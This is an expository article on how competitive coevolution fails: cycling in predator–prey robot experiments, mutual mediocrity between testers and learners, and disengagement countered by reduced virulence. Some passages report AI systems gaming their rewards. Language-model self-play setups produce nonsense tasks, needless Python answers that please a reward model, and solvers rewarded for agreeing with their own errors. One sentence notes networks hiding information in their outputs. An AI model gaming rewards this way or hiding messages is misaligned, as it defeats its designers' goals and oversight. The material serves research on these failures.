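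Larger populations can correct the direction in some games, but not in perfectly balanced ones. *Intransitivity revisited coevolutionary dynamics of numbers games* (Funes and Pujals, 2005), the published version of the analysis, found that separating teachers from learners changes the outcome in balanced games.

This steady progress seems compatible with the failures that Noble describes, because the conditions differed. The original players had ten numbers with an upper limit, and mutation pushed high values back down. The limit alone makes a large difference. Funes and Pujals proved that even when a best player exists, their algorithm approaches that player but never settles on it.

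If a player is at (9.9, 9.9) and each number is limited to 10, mutants that improve both numbers must fall in a square with sides of 0.1. Mutants that gain slightly on one number and lose more on the other outnumber them by about 19 to 1, because the loss can be anything up to about 1. As the player gets closer to (10, 10), a larger share of its victories move it away from that corner.

### What the number games say about real contests

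The number games prove that selection against opponents can fail even without a bug in the simulator, a badly written reward or any complicated behaviour. Selecting directly on the total would avoid all these failures, but designers who use contests because they have no such measure cannot do this.

The inventors of these games chose rules that would produce the failures, so the games do not show how often the failures occur in practice. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) reports that real competitive systems are predominantly hierarchical and demonstrates a mechanism that could explain why. Selection often makes populations more alike, and competition among similar players approaches a perfect ranking. If small changes in a player cause only small changes in its results, whichever of two similar players does better against one opponent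 tends to do better against the others too, which makes cycles among similar players unlikely.

The least-difference game is not smooth in this way. The dimension that decides a match switches abruptly, however similar the players are, and dividing all six numbers in the worked example by 100 leaves the cycle intact. The game is therefore a poor guide to how common cycles are among close relatives.

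A population can cycle over a longer period even if closely related players can be ranked consistently. For example, suppose players are arranged around a circle and each beats anyone less than half a turn behind it. Any group of close neighbours has a perfect ranking, but a population that keeps moving towards its current winner will go all the way round. Someone who compares only neighbouring generations won't notice the cycle.

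Intransitivity also occurs in living organisms. Lehigh University reported a case in evolving yeast, where competition between populations depended partly on a virus their ancestor carried. Co-author Sean Buskirk called the study the first laboratory evolution experiment to document such an interaction and explain its mechanism. That suggests well-explained cases are rare, though few experimenters may have looked for them, since finding one requires contests between populations that would not normally meet.

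Theorists have begun to prove guarantees for games played by computer instead of relying on examples. In *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm*, Benford and Lehre prove a limit on how many simulated games one coevolutionary algorithm needs for impartial combinatorial games, the family that includes Nim. They still regard cycling as an especially serious problem where payoffs are intransitive. No such guarantee covers physical robots that chase each other, so researchers have had to look for cycles in records of the robots' past contests.

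## Did coevolved pursuing and evading robots improve or go round in circles?

Chases became a standard test of competitive coevolution in the 1990s. Miller and Cliff (1994) recommended them because they are common in nature, require continuous control of movement, and produce some of the most challenging arms races. In the best-known experiments, which used small wheeled robots, predators and prey evolved effective ways to hunt and escape within a few generations. After that, new generations were often no better than earlier ones, and the same kinds of strategy kept returning.

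### Cliff and Miller's simulated chases

In 1995 and 1996, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller published results from simulations in which one robot chased another in two dimensions. A neural network controlled each robot and evolved along with the placement of the robot's eyes. Pursuers usually evolved eyes at the front, like cheetahs, while evaders evolved eyes that pointed sideways or even backwards, like gazelles.

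It is less clear whether the two sides kept improving. Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada's *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots* reports that some of these agents could pursue or evade opponents from some hundred generations earlier, but not every run produced successful pursuers and evaders. Nolfi and Floreano's *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* quotes Cliff and Miller describing both types as "rather specially adapted to their opponents' current counter-strategies", which is overspecialisation.

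### The Khepera experiments

Floreano and colleagues used the Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree field of view. The prey had no camera but could move twice as fast, at up to 160 mm per second in the simulations. Both had eight infrared sensors, which could detect a wall about 3 cm away but another robot only at about 1 cm. The sensors left blind spots on the robot's sides, where the wheels and motors were. The arena was a square 47 cm wide, with high white walls that helped the predator's camera pick out a black knob on the prey.

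A small neural network turned the sensor readings into wheel speeds, and evolution set the strengths of its connections. The team did most runs in simulation but also evolved physical robots, which took about 40 hours of continuous operation.

| | Simulated robots | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in each population | 100 | 20 |
| Generations | 100 | 25 |
| Opponents | Best robots of the last 10 generations | Best robots of the last 5 generations |
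| Longest contest | 500 control steps | 500 control steps, about 35 seconds |

In Nolfi and Floreano's simulations, the predator scored 1 if it touched the prey and 0 if it didn't, and the prey scored the opposite. The physical robots' score depended on how long the prey lasted. If a robot had *K* contests and contest *k* lasted *x<sub>k</sub>* steps, the scores were

$$F_{\text{prey}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{x_k}{500} \qquad F_{\text{predator}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1 - \frac{x_k}{500}\right)$$

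If the predator hits the prey after 400 steps, for example, that contest is worth 0.8 to the prey and 0.2 to the predator.

Cliff and Miller had also rewarded pursuers for getting close. Floreano and colleagues selected their predators only for quick contact, and found that they did not keep close to the prey. The best ones often waited for the right moment to attack, so a reward for closeness would have counted against an effective hunting method.

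Even with a simple score, some loopholes remained. The predator's camera refreshed more slowly in dim light, and the prey exploited this in exploratory trials, so the team hung a halogen lamp over the arena.

### Strategies that kept coming back

Nolfi and Floreano ran the simulation ten times and found the same two kinds of predator and two kinds of prey in every run:

- Chasing predators tracked the prey and drove towards it.
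- Ambushing predators tracked the prey but stayed in roughly the same area, and attacked only when the prey was in a favourable position.
- Hiding prey stayed still or close to a wall, and tried to escape when their sensors detected the predator.
- Running prey moved fast around the arena, avoiding both the walls and the predator.

Chasing works well against prey that hide, because the predator can approach from a blind spot. Running defeats chasing, because the prey is faster. Ambushing catches running prey, which sooner or later come within reach. Hiding then defeats ambushing, because neither robot approaches the other, so the predator does better to chase again.

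In the best-performing run, prey started running at generation 21, stopped 15 generations later, and started again at generations 58 and 98. Predators adopted the ambush at generation 10, switched to chasing 28 generations later, and rediscovered the ambush at generation 57. This description is simplified, because each strategy had many variants and beat its rival only with some probability, and a population could contain several strategies at once.

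Prey also evolved a combined strategy that might have ended the cycle. They moved in circles while they waited, then ran as soon as they detected the predator. In principle this works against both chasing and ambushing, but prey sometimes detected a predator too late when it approached from a blind spot.

The physical robots behaved similarly. At generation 13, the prey ran and the predator ambushed it. By generation 20, the prey was spinning on the spot and dodging, and a predator that missed would turn in a small circle and attack again. At generation 22, the prey was again moving fast along the walls, and predators that followed it crashed. In a clear case of forgetting, they had lost the ability to avoid walls, which their recent ancestors had not needed because they reached the prey so quickly. However, the 25 generations covered only one rise and fall in the scores, so the evidence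 that strategies returned repeatedly comes from the simulations.

### Measuring progress when every score is relative

The scores recorded during a run were relative to the opponents, so they could not show whether the robots had improved. In the simulations, the two sides' scores repeatedly rose and fell, one rising as the other fell, and this continued when the researchers extended a run to 500 generations.

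Cliff and Miller's solution was to hold extra contests after the run. They matched the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from its own generation and every earlier one, and showed the results as a grid of shaded squares called a CIAO plot ("Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponent"). Nolfi and Floreano used a variant called a master tournament, which also includes opponents from later generations. For a run of 100 generations, a CIAO plot for one side needs 5,050 pairings and a master tournament needs 10,000.

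These tests revealed weaknesses that did not show in the ordinary scores. In *Adaptive Behavior in Competing Co-Evolving Species*, Floreano and Nolfi describe predators from around generation 90 that could hardly catch the best prey of generations 0–10, 35–50 and 70–80, although the predators' average score at the time was fairly high. These predators had evolved a "spider-strategy" of slowly backing against a wall and waiting for fast-moving prey to approach. The strategy worked well against the ten recent opponents they had faced during selection.

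In Nolfi and Floreano's basic experiment, master tournament results sometimes rose and then dropped suddenly. Because the drops came at different times in different runs, the average over ten runs did not rise. A master tournament can still help a designer decide which robot to keep. In the physical experiment, Floreano and colleagues found the best predators and prey at generation 20 of 25, so a designer who took the final champions would have got worse robots.

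Both methods use opponents from a single run, so even a perfect record can mean little, as in Miconi and Channon's cube contests. A stricter test uses opponents that evolved independently.

Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera and compared two groups of runs. One group tested robots against opponents from all previous generations, and the other used only opponents from the last ten. The group with older opponents improved more in its own master tournaments. But when the best robots from both groups met, those that had faced only recent opponents tended to win.

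### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi (2007) argues in *The Road to Everywhere* that much of the confusion about coevolution comes from using the word "progress" for improvement against current opponents (local progress), past opponents (historical progress), and all possible opponents (global progress).

Three generations of prey are enough to show the difference. Suppose the prey hide in generation 1, run in generation 2 and hide again in generation 3, while the predators chase in generation 1 and ambush in generation 2. Each new generation of prey evolves against the previous generation of predators. For simplicity, assume that each strategy always beats the one it counters.

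| Prey | Against generation 1 predators (chasing) | Against generation 2 predators (ambushing) |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 1: hiding | Caught | Escapes |
| Generation 2: running | Escapes | Caught |
| Generation 3: hiding | Caught | Escapes |

Generation 2 escapes the chasing predators that caught generation 1, and generation 3 escapes the ambushing predators that caught generation 2, so each step is local progress. But generation 3 has returned to generation 1's strategy, and every generation escapes exactly one of the two types of predator, so there is no historical progress.

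If the prey in generation 3 instead circled and then ran, escaping both types of predator, that would show historical progress but not global progress, because the prey could still lose to a new kind of predator that attacked from their blind spot.

Natural selection directly rewards only local progress. Coevolution "certainly helps maintain movement", Miconi writes, but constant change in the opponents has no guaranteed direction.

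CIAO plots and master tournaments measure historical progress. Contests against independently evolved opponents provide better evidence of global progress, but they can't prove it either, because those opponents are only a sample of all possible opponents.

### When a tartan pattern means nothing

CIAO plots can also be misleading about cycling. Cliff and Miller expected steady progress to appear as smooth shading from dark to light, and regular cycling as diagonal bands. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) looked at 22 published plots and found that none had regular bands. Eight showed progress, four were largely uniform, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern of lines and rectangles. Some researchers, including Floreano and Nolfi, had interpreted the tartan pattern as evidence of cycling.

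To find out what the pattern means, Cartlidge and Bullock coevolved two populations that played rock–paper–scissors, a game known to have a cycle in its rules. They ran three versions for 256 generations each:

1. Each player's genes gave its probabilities of choosing rock, paper and scissors. The populations cycled about every 40 generations, and the plot showed diagonal bands.
2. Each player was a small program whose next move depended on its opponent's last one. Strategies still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot was tartan.
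3. The players were the same kind of program, but they reproduced at random, whatever their scores. With no selection there was only random drift, yet the plot was again tartan.

The cycles in the second version were irregular because of the way the programs mutated. Some mutations changed nothing and others transformed a player's behaviour, so the right counter-strategy could take a long or a short time to appear. Cartlidge and Bullock argue that the same is true of most complex problems, which would make irregular cycles much more common than regular ones.

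A tartan plot cannot distinguish irregular cycling from drift, so they recommend also checking the order of events. In the second version, whenever the best player in one population favoured rock, the best player in the other soon favoured paper. Under random drift, neither population's strategy helped predict the other's.

Nolfi and Floreano watched the robots and identified their strategies rather than relying only on a plot. But the timing of those strategies in their best run only partly fits the proposed cycle. As expected, prey stopped running at generation 36, while predators were ambushing, and predators switched to chasing two generations later. However, prey had first started running at generation 21, when predators had already been ambushing for 11 generations, even though ambushing counters running. When the two strategies returned, ambushing again came first, by one generation.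 The run clearly shows that old strategies came back, but it is weaker evidence that they did so in a fixed order.

### What reduced the cycling

Nolfi and Floreano suspected that the prey kept changing strategy because their poor senses prevented them from improving the one they had. They gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree field of view and left the score and the choice of opponents unchanged. Averaged over ten runs, both predators and prey now improved significantly over the generations in the master tournaments, although the prey usually did better. So a score based only on recent opponents doesn't always lead to cycling, which also depends on whether the robots' bodies and senses let them improve.

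They also tried varying the surroundings, with each robot competing in five arenas that differed in size, shape and obstacles. An ability such as avoiding obstacles is useful whatever the opponent does, so a mutant that loses it when switching strategy is at a disadvantage. Some runs improved significantly, but the average rose only slightly, and only during the first 20 generations.

Robots could also change their behaviour during a contest instead of waiting for evolution to change it. Floreano and Nolfi compared robots with fixed controllers to robots whose controllers included random noise or adjusted their connections during the chase. Prey used the noise to move unpredictably, while predators benefited from adjusting their connections. Later predator–prey experiments did break the cycles.

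### Is cycling a form of gaming?

A run that cycles might qualify as specification gaming. The designer wants predators that are better than their ancestors, but the score depends only on performance against recent prey. Each population does what the score rewards, but the designer may still end up with a strategy from 50 generations ago.

However, every win is genuine, as in the cube contests and the number games. No robot gains from the cycle either, whereas the prey that exploited the slow camera gained directly from a flaw in the apparatus. Cycling is better described as a failure of specification without a loophole. Designers could add the missing requirement by also testing robots against older opponents.

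How serious the failure is depends on what the designer hoped for. *Competitive Co-Evolutionary Robotics* presents the method as a way to develop machines "capable of setting their own goals" as challenges change, which is much more ambitious than catching the current prey.

Nolfi and Floreano reply that cycling may not be a failure. If no strategy works against every opponent, the best a population can do is adopt whatever works now and stay ready to change. They conclude that a cycle should then be considered "an optimal solution". Floreano and colleagues make the same point when they write that "the optimum is always now".

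Nolfi and Floreano found some evidence that no robot was unbeatable. They kept the best coevolved robots fixed and evolved new opponents from scratch. In their earlier experiments, the new opponents soon reached optimal or nearly optimal performance against these robots. A later setup with lamps and obstacles was a partial exception, because new predators usually failed to catch the coevolved prey.

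Floreano and colleagues also tested about 4.2 million variants of the prey's controller, covering every combination of positive and negative connections, against nine predators. They divided the variants into 100 groups, and every group contained several prey with a perfect score. But the robots always started in the same position in this test, so a prey could do well with a single lucky route.

Even if every robot has an opponent that beats it, some robots may be better than others, and a mixture of strategies may be better than any single one. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose randomly among the three moves with equal probability. In Cartlidge and Bullock's first version of the game, a player's genes could encode almost exactly that mixture, yet the populations kept cycling through worse strategies. Cycling therefore doesn't prove that a game lacks a good general solution.

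Cycles also occur in nature. Cartlidge and Bullock cite the side-blotched lizard, whose males have three competing mating strategies that rose and fell in frequency over a six-year study. An engineer might accept cycling if both robot populations keep evolving together. But if the engineer stops the run and uses a single predator, it will have whatever strategy was winning at the time, and the next prey it meets may already be able to counter that strategy.

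## How do two opposing populations settle into mutual mediocrity?

Instead of cycling, coevolving populations can settle into a mediocre stable state, where both sides score acceptably against each other but neither is good at the task. Cartlidge compares this to a local optimum in ordinary search, a design that no small change improves. In coevolution, though, small changes may well make a player better at the task. They don't spread because they earn no reward against the current opponents.

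### A backgammon champion and its mutants

Early researchers in artificial intelligence hoped that programs could master games by playing themselves, but such programs usually developed eccentric strategies that failed against experts. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, was an exception. It learned backgammon largely through self-play and became one of the best players in the world. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that much of this success was due to the game itself, so they tried a far weaker learning algorithm on it.

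Their player was a neural network with 3,980 adjustable weights, all of which started at zero. It rated every position it could legally reach and moved to the one it rated highest. Each generation had three steps:

1. The program added random noise to the champion's weights to make a challenger.
2. The two networks played two pairs of games. Both games in a pair used the same dice rolls, with the order of play reversed.
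3. If the challenger won at least three of the four games, the program moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

In an earlier version, a winning challenger replaced the champion. The networks improved quickly and then "sank into mediocrity", but Pollack and Blair attributed this to luck rather than a stable state. In four independent games between equal players, a given player has a 31% chance of winning at least three. Pollack and Blair later required five wins out of six and then seven out of eight, which would cut that chance to 11% and then 3.5%.

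After 100,000 generations the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. When ten new players were trained with the same timetable for tightening the rule, only one was competitive. When the rule tightened only after challengers had begun to succeed more than 15% of the time, all ten were competitive.

In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) replied that these players were substantially weaker than the self-taught networks of 1992. Tesauro suggested that the simple algorithm may have found only a linear approximation to good play, in which each feature of a position adds a fixed amount to its rating. The learning method therefore mattered more than Pollack and Blair had concluded, though a crude search still improved a great deal by playing itself.

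Pollack and Blair also tested how much the changing opponent contributed. They trained new networks against fixed opponents, taken from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the first run. Networks facing the weakest opponent learned quickly until they were winning most games. Those facing the strongest learned very slowly at first because they hardly ever won. Networks that faced their own current champion did better than all three groups, averaged over four runs each. The champion kept the chance of winning near 50%, which made each game's result more informative.

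### The game about what gets taught

If opponents of matched strength work so well, why had self-play failed so often in other games? Pollack and Blair attribute the failures to a second game, which they call the meta-game of learning, that the two sides play on top of the first. One side acts as a teacher who tries to expose weaknesses, and the other as a student who tries to "placate the teacher and avoid further correction". In the backgammon runs, the challenger was the teacher and the champion was the student, which kept its weights unless the challenger beat it. A champion could therefore survive either by playing well or by keeping play within a narrow range where challengers found nothing to exploit.

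A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. A tester earns 3 points when the learner passes and loses 1 point for setting a hard test. The learner also earns 3 points for passing and loses 1 point for studying. Any learner can pass the easy test, but only one that has studied can pass the hard test.

| | Learner coasts | Learner studies |
|---|---|---|
| Tester sets an easy test | Tester 3, learner 3 | Tester 3, learner 2 |
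| Tester sets a hard test | Tester −1, learner 0 | Tester 2, learner 2 |

The designer wants the cell where the tester sets hard tests and the learner studies. But from there the tester gains a point by going back to easy tests, and then the learner gains a point by coasting. That puts them in the top left cell, where neither can do better by changing alone. A tester that switches to hard tests drops from 3 to −1, and a learner that starts to study drops from 3 to 2. This is a Nash equilibrium, and Pollack and Blair define mediocre stable states as Nash equilibria of the meta-game.

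Selection alone can produce this outcome, without anyone reasoning about the table. If half the testers initially set hard tests and half the learners study, testers who set easy tests average 3 points and those who set hard tests average 0.5, so easy tests spread. Studying also spreads at first, because it averages 2 points while coasting averages 1.5. Once more than two thirds of the tests are easy, coasting earns more than studying, and selection begins to remove the learners who study, which are the ones the designer wanted.

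Changing the tester's reward can replace this problem with another. In *Co-evolutionary Learning*, Sklar, Blair and Pollack (1998) consider software tutors that adapt to human students. A tutor rewarded for the student's correct answers may stick to familiar material, while one rewarded for wrong answers may ask questions far beyond the student. A tutor rewarded for covering a lot of material may present more than students can absorb, and one rewarded for their attention or approval may become "a mere entertainer". Pollack and Blair make the same point about human teachers who receive good evaluations for not asking harder questions.

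### Accommodation without an agreement

Pollack and Blair call these arrangements collusion, but accommodation is a better word. Collusion usually means that the parties know what they are doing and expect each other to keep to a deal. These arrangements can arise without any such understanding, or any communication, because selection keeps the combinations of traits that reward each other. Blocking communication between the two sides would therefore not prevent them.

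Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, describe how this can begin within a single population. Chess programs, for example, might be able to steer a game towards blocked or open positions. If many programs steer towards blocked positions, skill in those positions becomes more valuable. As that skill spreads, steering towards them becomes more rewarding, and the population gradually stops exploring open play.

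A second population can break this loop. If population A keeps steering towards blocked positions, population B gets better at them, so A does worse there and selection favours other strategies. But if B's programs also begin to steer towards blocked positions, A's skill in them becomes valuable again, and the two populations reinforce each other's habit. Whether the second population breaks the loop or strengthens it depends on the game. Blair and Pollack call coevolution "a two-edged sword" because it removes some opportunities for accommodation and creates others.

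Mutual mediocrity is closer to specification gaming than the robots' cycles were. A learner that passes an easy test has really passed, but the designer introduced an evolving tester so that passing would show ability, and the two sides have together settled on tests too easy to show it. Thrown games, such as those between chess players who always lose as black, are a clearer case.

### Why backgammon seemed to escape

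Backgammon gives two players few ways to settle into mutual mediocrity. It has no draws, so they can't settle for half a point each. In chess or tic-tac-toe, players can repeat the same few lines of play, but dice push a backgammon game into positions that neither player chose. Play can also get from almost any position to any other, so one decisive move can't confine the rest of the game to familiar positions.

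Trading wins is also difficult, because a player who tries to lose by blundering early may still win with lucky dice. To measure this, Pollack and Blair had their best network play itself, collected 100 positions at each stage of the game, and played each one out with 200 different dice sequences. While the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, a player's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%. Dice alone don't guarantee this, since in Monopoly an early lead in property tends to grow.

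Blair and Pollack see a similar resistance in Sims's cube contests. One species could in principle always keep the cube on the left of the arena while the other learned to fetch it only from there. But space is continuous, so a creature that handles the left side well can extend its range in small steps, each of which gives it a small advantage. Creatures could also improve in many independent ways, such as by evolving a slightly longer arm or better sensors.

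These explanations of the two successes are reasonable, but Blair and Pollack offer them as hypotheses, and neither paper reports the direct test, which would be to run backgammon without the dice or without the reversals. It is also unclear why the backgammon champion stopped improving. It may have reached a mediocre stable state, or the search method may have been unable to learn anything more complicated.

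### What a zero-sum payoff rules out

In a zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses. The payoffs in the table above aren't zero-sum, because both sides earn 3 points in the top left cell and their total changes from cell to cell. If the tester lost a point for every point the learner gained, the two would never both prefer one outcome to another, so they would have no reason to bargain. A tester that found a harder question would take points from the learner. Pollack and Blair note that learning in zero-sum games can be shown to reach optimal play for both sides if self-play is used appropriately. Not every algorithm achieves this, as the populations that cycled through rock–paper–scissors show.

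Backgammon, chess and tic-tac-toe are all zero-sum, yet Pollack and Blair worry about accommodation in chess and tic-tac-toe because the score in a game differs from the reward a player gets from selection. If a champion keeps its place whenever it avoids defeat, a draw is as good for it as a win. Anything that lets a player survive without outplaying its opponent can make the meta-game non-zero-sum, even if the game itself is zero-sum.

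Scoring rules can have the same effect. Suppose a league gives 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and two equally matched programs would draw every game if they both tried to win. Two draws earn each program 2 points, but if they take turns losing on purpose, each earns 3. In a single pair of games this arrangement is fragile, because the program that wins the first game can play properly in the second, draw it and finish with 4 points. Repeated play can make the arrangement stable. If the other program responds by playing properly from then on, the program that broke the arrangement gains 1 point once and loses 1 in every later pair of games. If a win were worth 1 point and a draw half a point, trading wins would earn the programs no more than drawing.

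A shared payoff most directly encourages the two sides to accommodate each other. For example, neural networks trained on a joint loss can satisfy it by hiding information in their outputs.

In *Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning* (1998), Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack used a prediction game to explore the balance between shared and opposed interests. One agent, the generator, produces a stream of zeros and ones, and other agents try to predict the next bit. If generator and predictor both gain from a correct prediction, a stream of only zeros gives both a perfect score. If the generator gains only when the predictor is wrong, it does best by looking random. A predictor that guesses blindly is then right half the time, and both sides can hold that score without learning anything. Ficici and Pollack therefore combined the two pressures, so that the generator had to be predictable to a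 friendly predictor but not to a hostile one. Neither a constant stream nor a random one achieves this.

Later experiments with simple machines playing games of this kind partly support the idea. Purely competitive and purely cooperative populations both became complex faster than random drift would explain, and mixed populations did so even faster. But further analysis found that much of the added structure can be non-adaptive, meaning it contributes little to how well the machines play.

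### Paying for tests that are hard but passable

If payoffs cause the problem, a designer can try to change them. Pollack and Blair observe that a teacher will ask questions that are too easy if its rewards follow the student's too closely, and may ask questions that are too hard if its rewards run directly against the student's. One compromise is to reward the teacher for difficulty, but only when the student passes.

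To see how this works, let a test have difficulty *d* and a learner have skill *s*, and suppose the learner passes with probability 1 − *d*/*s* for difficulties up to *s*. If the tester earns *d* points for a pass and nothing for a failure, its expected reward is

$$R(d) = d\left(1 - \frac{d}{s}\right)$$

The tester's average reward is highest at *d* = *s*/2, where the learner passes half the time and the tester earns *s*/4. When the learner's skill doubles, the best difficulty and the tester's reward both double, so the tester gains from having a better learner. If the tester instead earned a fixed amount for every pass, it would choose a difficulty of zero, and if it earned a fixed amount for every failure, it would choose *s* or more.

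Bader-Natal and Pollack (2005), in *Motivating Appropriate Challenges in a Reciprocal Tutoring System*, tried to create such incentives for people with an internet game in which students chose words for each other to spell. The scoring, which they call the Teacher's Dilemma, rewarded players for choosing suitably difficult words, so each player had to work out what the partner could spell. Students responded to the incentives. Bader-Natal (2008), in *The Teacher's Dilemma*, set out general criteria for games of this kind and showed that three games meet them with rational players under ideal conditions. In computer simulations, imperfect players moved towards the same behaviour over time. Bader-Natal also collected data from thousands of students who used the games on the web.

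An arrangement can persist even when another offers a better payoff. If the tester in the table instead earns 5 points for a pass on a hard test and 1 for a pass on an easy one, and still loses 1 point for setting a hard test, then hard tests and studying become a stable pair, with 4 points for the tester and 2 for the learner. But easy tests and coasting are still stable too. A tester that switches first meets a learner that hasn't studied and drops from 1 point to −1, and a learner that studies first gains nothing. Antoci likewise finds that either difficult or easy courses can emerge in a model of university teachers whose ratings depend partly on how their students do in a follow-up course.

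Gradual increases in difficulty can help the two populations escape mediocrity. If the tester can make a test slightly harder, so that a coasting learner still passes most of the time, neither side has to take a large loss before the other changes. Blair and Pollack saw this advantage in Sims's continuous arena. Cartlidge reports another remedy, which combines measures to preserve diversity with reduced virulence, a limit on how much tests gain from defeating every candidate.

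### Language models that set their own tasks

In 2025, several research teams applied the same idea to language models, with one copy of a model setting tasks and another solving them. This training needs no human-written problems, but the setter's reward has to keep the tasks useful.

*Absolute Zero* (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to both set and solve small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output. The solver attempts each task several times. If a fraction *p* of the attempts succeed, the setter earns 1 − *p*, or nothing if they all fail. The setter therefore earns 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and zero for one that it always gets right. This removes the reward for easy agreement, but it favours tasks that the solver can barely do, including those it gets right by luck. The system therefore runs each proposed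 program first and rejects it if it crashes or gives different outputs on repeated runs. Running the program also supplies the correct answer, so the two roles can't agree on a wrong one. The average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of mathematics and programming.

Most questions have no program that can check the answer. In *R-Zero* (2025), Chengsong Huang and colleagues started a "challenger" and a "solver" from the same model and used the solver's most common answer as the correct one. If a share *p* of its answers match that majority, the challenger earns

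$$1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

before deductions. It earns the full point when half the answers agree and nothing when they all do. Because a challenger could keep repeating one good question, it also loses points for questions that resemble others in the batch. The solver then trains only on questions where between three and seven of ten answers match the majority.

The method improved a model with 4 billion parameters by 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on tests of general reasoning. But the training signal got worse as the questions got harder. In the first round, 79% of the majority answers were correct, but only 63% were by the third. The solver was increasingly earning rewards for agreeing with its own mistakes, which no opponent had an incentive to correct. When Huang and colleagues continued for more rounds, performance eventually fell at every model size they tried,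 though the decline came later in larger models.

*Language Self-Play* (2025), by Jakub Grudzien Kuba and colleagues at Meta, began with a zero-sum design for ordinary instructions. A separate reward model scored the solver's replies, and low scores rewarded the challenger. This removes the incentive to set easy tasks, but it also rewards instructions that are hard to answer only because they make no sense. Kuba and colleagues found that play could degenerate into such nonsense. In another common failure, the solver answered most requests in Python code, whether or not that was helpful, because the reward model scored code highly.

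To remedy this, they had a fixed copy of the model rate the quality of each exchange, and they added that rating to both players' rewards. The game was then no longer zero-sum, so both players could again gain together. This is safer than the shared payoff in the table only if it is hard to earn a high rating with poor work. Unlike an evolving opponent, the rater doesn't change when the players find a way to do that.

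## What happens when one side wins every contest, and does weakening it help?

Disengagement occurs when one population wins every contest, so scores stop guiding selection in either population. In a mediocre stable state, by contrast, both populations earn acceptable scores. Disengagement can happen by luck between equals, as in the single-number game, but it is more likely when one side has the easier job. A randomly generated sorting network will fail to sort almost any jumbled list, and in a chase, evading is usually easier than pursuing, at least at first.

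Cartlidge gives the example of A-level mathematics, an exam that British universities use for admissions. In 2003, 38.9% of the students who took it got an A. Universities found it harder to tell the best applicants apart, and some considered bringing back entrance exams.

### How selection removes the most useful tests

Suppose that the parasites (the tests) have an advantage over the hosts (the candidate solutions).

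1. Most parasites beat every host they meet, but a few still lose to the better hosts.
2. Those few are the only parasites whose contests separate good hosts from bad ones. They also have the lowest scores, so they leave the fewest offspring.
3. Before long, every parasite beats every host.
4. The program goes on picking parents, but its choice is now random. Harmful mutations spread as easily as useful ones, and both populations drift towards whatever mutation alone produces.

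The scoring rule works as written throughout. It rewards difficulty, but the designer needs tests that some hosts pass and others fail.

Players can get identical scores by chance, even if the populations haven't fully disengaged. If each player meets only five opponents, everyone may win all five, although a different sample would have separated them. Populations can disengage because one side has succeeded. Once every sorting network is perfect, all lists score zero and start to drift. Cartlidge points out that the lists then tend to become easier to sort, which weakens the pressure on the networks to stay perfect.

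### Counting ones with unequal players

To study the problem, Cartlidge and Bullock gave parasites a built-in advantage in the single-number game. They evolved 25 hosts against 25 parasites. Each host was the usual 100-bit string. Each parasite had two such strings, and a position counted towards its value if either string had a one there. All strings began as zeros, and each player met five opponents.

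Without selection, hosts drift towards 50, as before. A parasite with random bits misses a position only if both its strings have a zero there. This happens a quarter of the time, so parasites drift towards 75. In a second experiment the parasites had three strings, which raises this figure to 87.5.

In the typical two-string run that Cartlidge and Bullock published, both sides improved quickly at first. They then disengaged from about generation 75 to generation 450, and hosts decayed towards 50 ones and parasites towards 75. This decay can be rapid because each bit had a 5% chance of flipping. Without selection, a host with 90 ones would average 86 after one generation and about 64 after ten.

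With three strings, the two sides disengaged almost immediately and never re-engaged. A rough calculation shows why the extra string mattered. If all the bits are random, a host has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of at least drawing with a two-string parasite, but only about a 1 in a billion chance against a three-string one. The hosts played 125 games per generation, so over 600 generations they were likely to draw or win at least once against two-string parasites, but not against three-string ones.

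### Rewarding parasites that sometimes lose

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy, reduced virulence, imitates a pattern in real diseases. Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits, and at first the virus killed more than 99% of those it infected. Milder strains then spread, because a rabbit that dies quickly has less time to pass the virus on. An algorithm can similarly favor milder parasites by giving less than the full reward to those that win every contest.

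In the 2002 experiment, a parasite earned most when its hosts won 25% of their contests. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing*, replaced this with an adjustable formula, which Cartlidge's thesis also uses:

$$f(x) = \frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2}$$

Here *x* is the parasite's score divided by the best parasite's score in that generation, and *v* is the virulence, which the designer sets between 0.5 and 1. The formula equals 1 − (1 − *x*/*v*)², so the reward peaks at 1 when *x* = *v* and falls on either side. The table gives the rewards when each parasite plays five games and the best parasite wins them all.

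| Games won | Reward if *v* = 1 | Reward if *v* = 0.75 | Reward if *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

Setting *v* to 1 doesn't change the ranking. At 0.75, a parasite that wins every game ranks below those that win three or four, and at 0.5 it scores zero. Only the ranking matters in these experiments, because the program picked each parent by drawing five individuals and taking the fittest.

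Weakening the parasites worked well in the counting game. With the 2002 version of the reward, every run against three-string parasites stayed engaged, and both sides reached higher values than under ordinary scoring.

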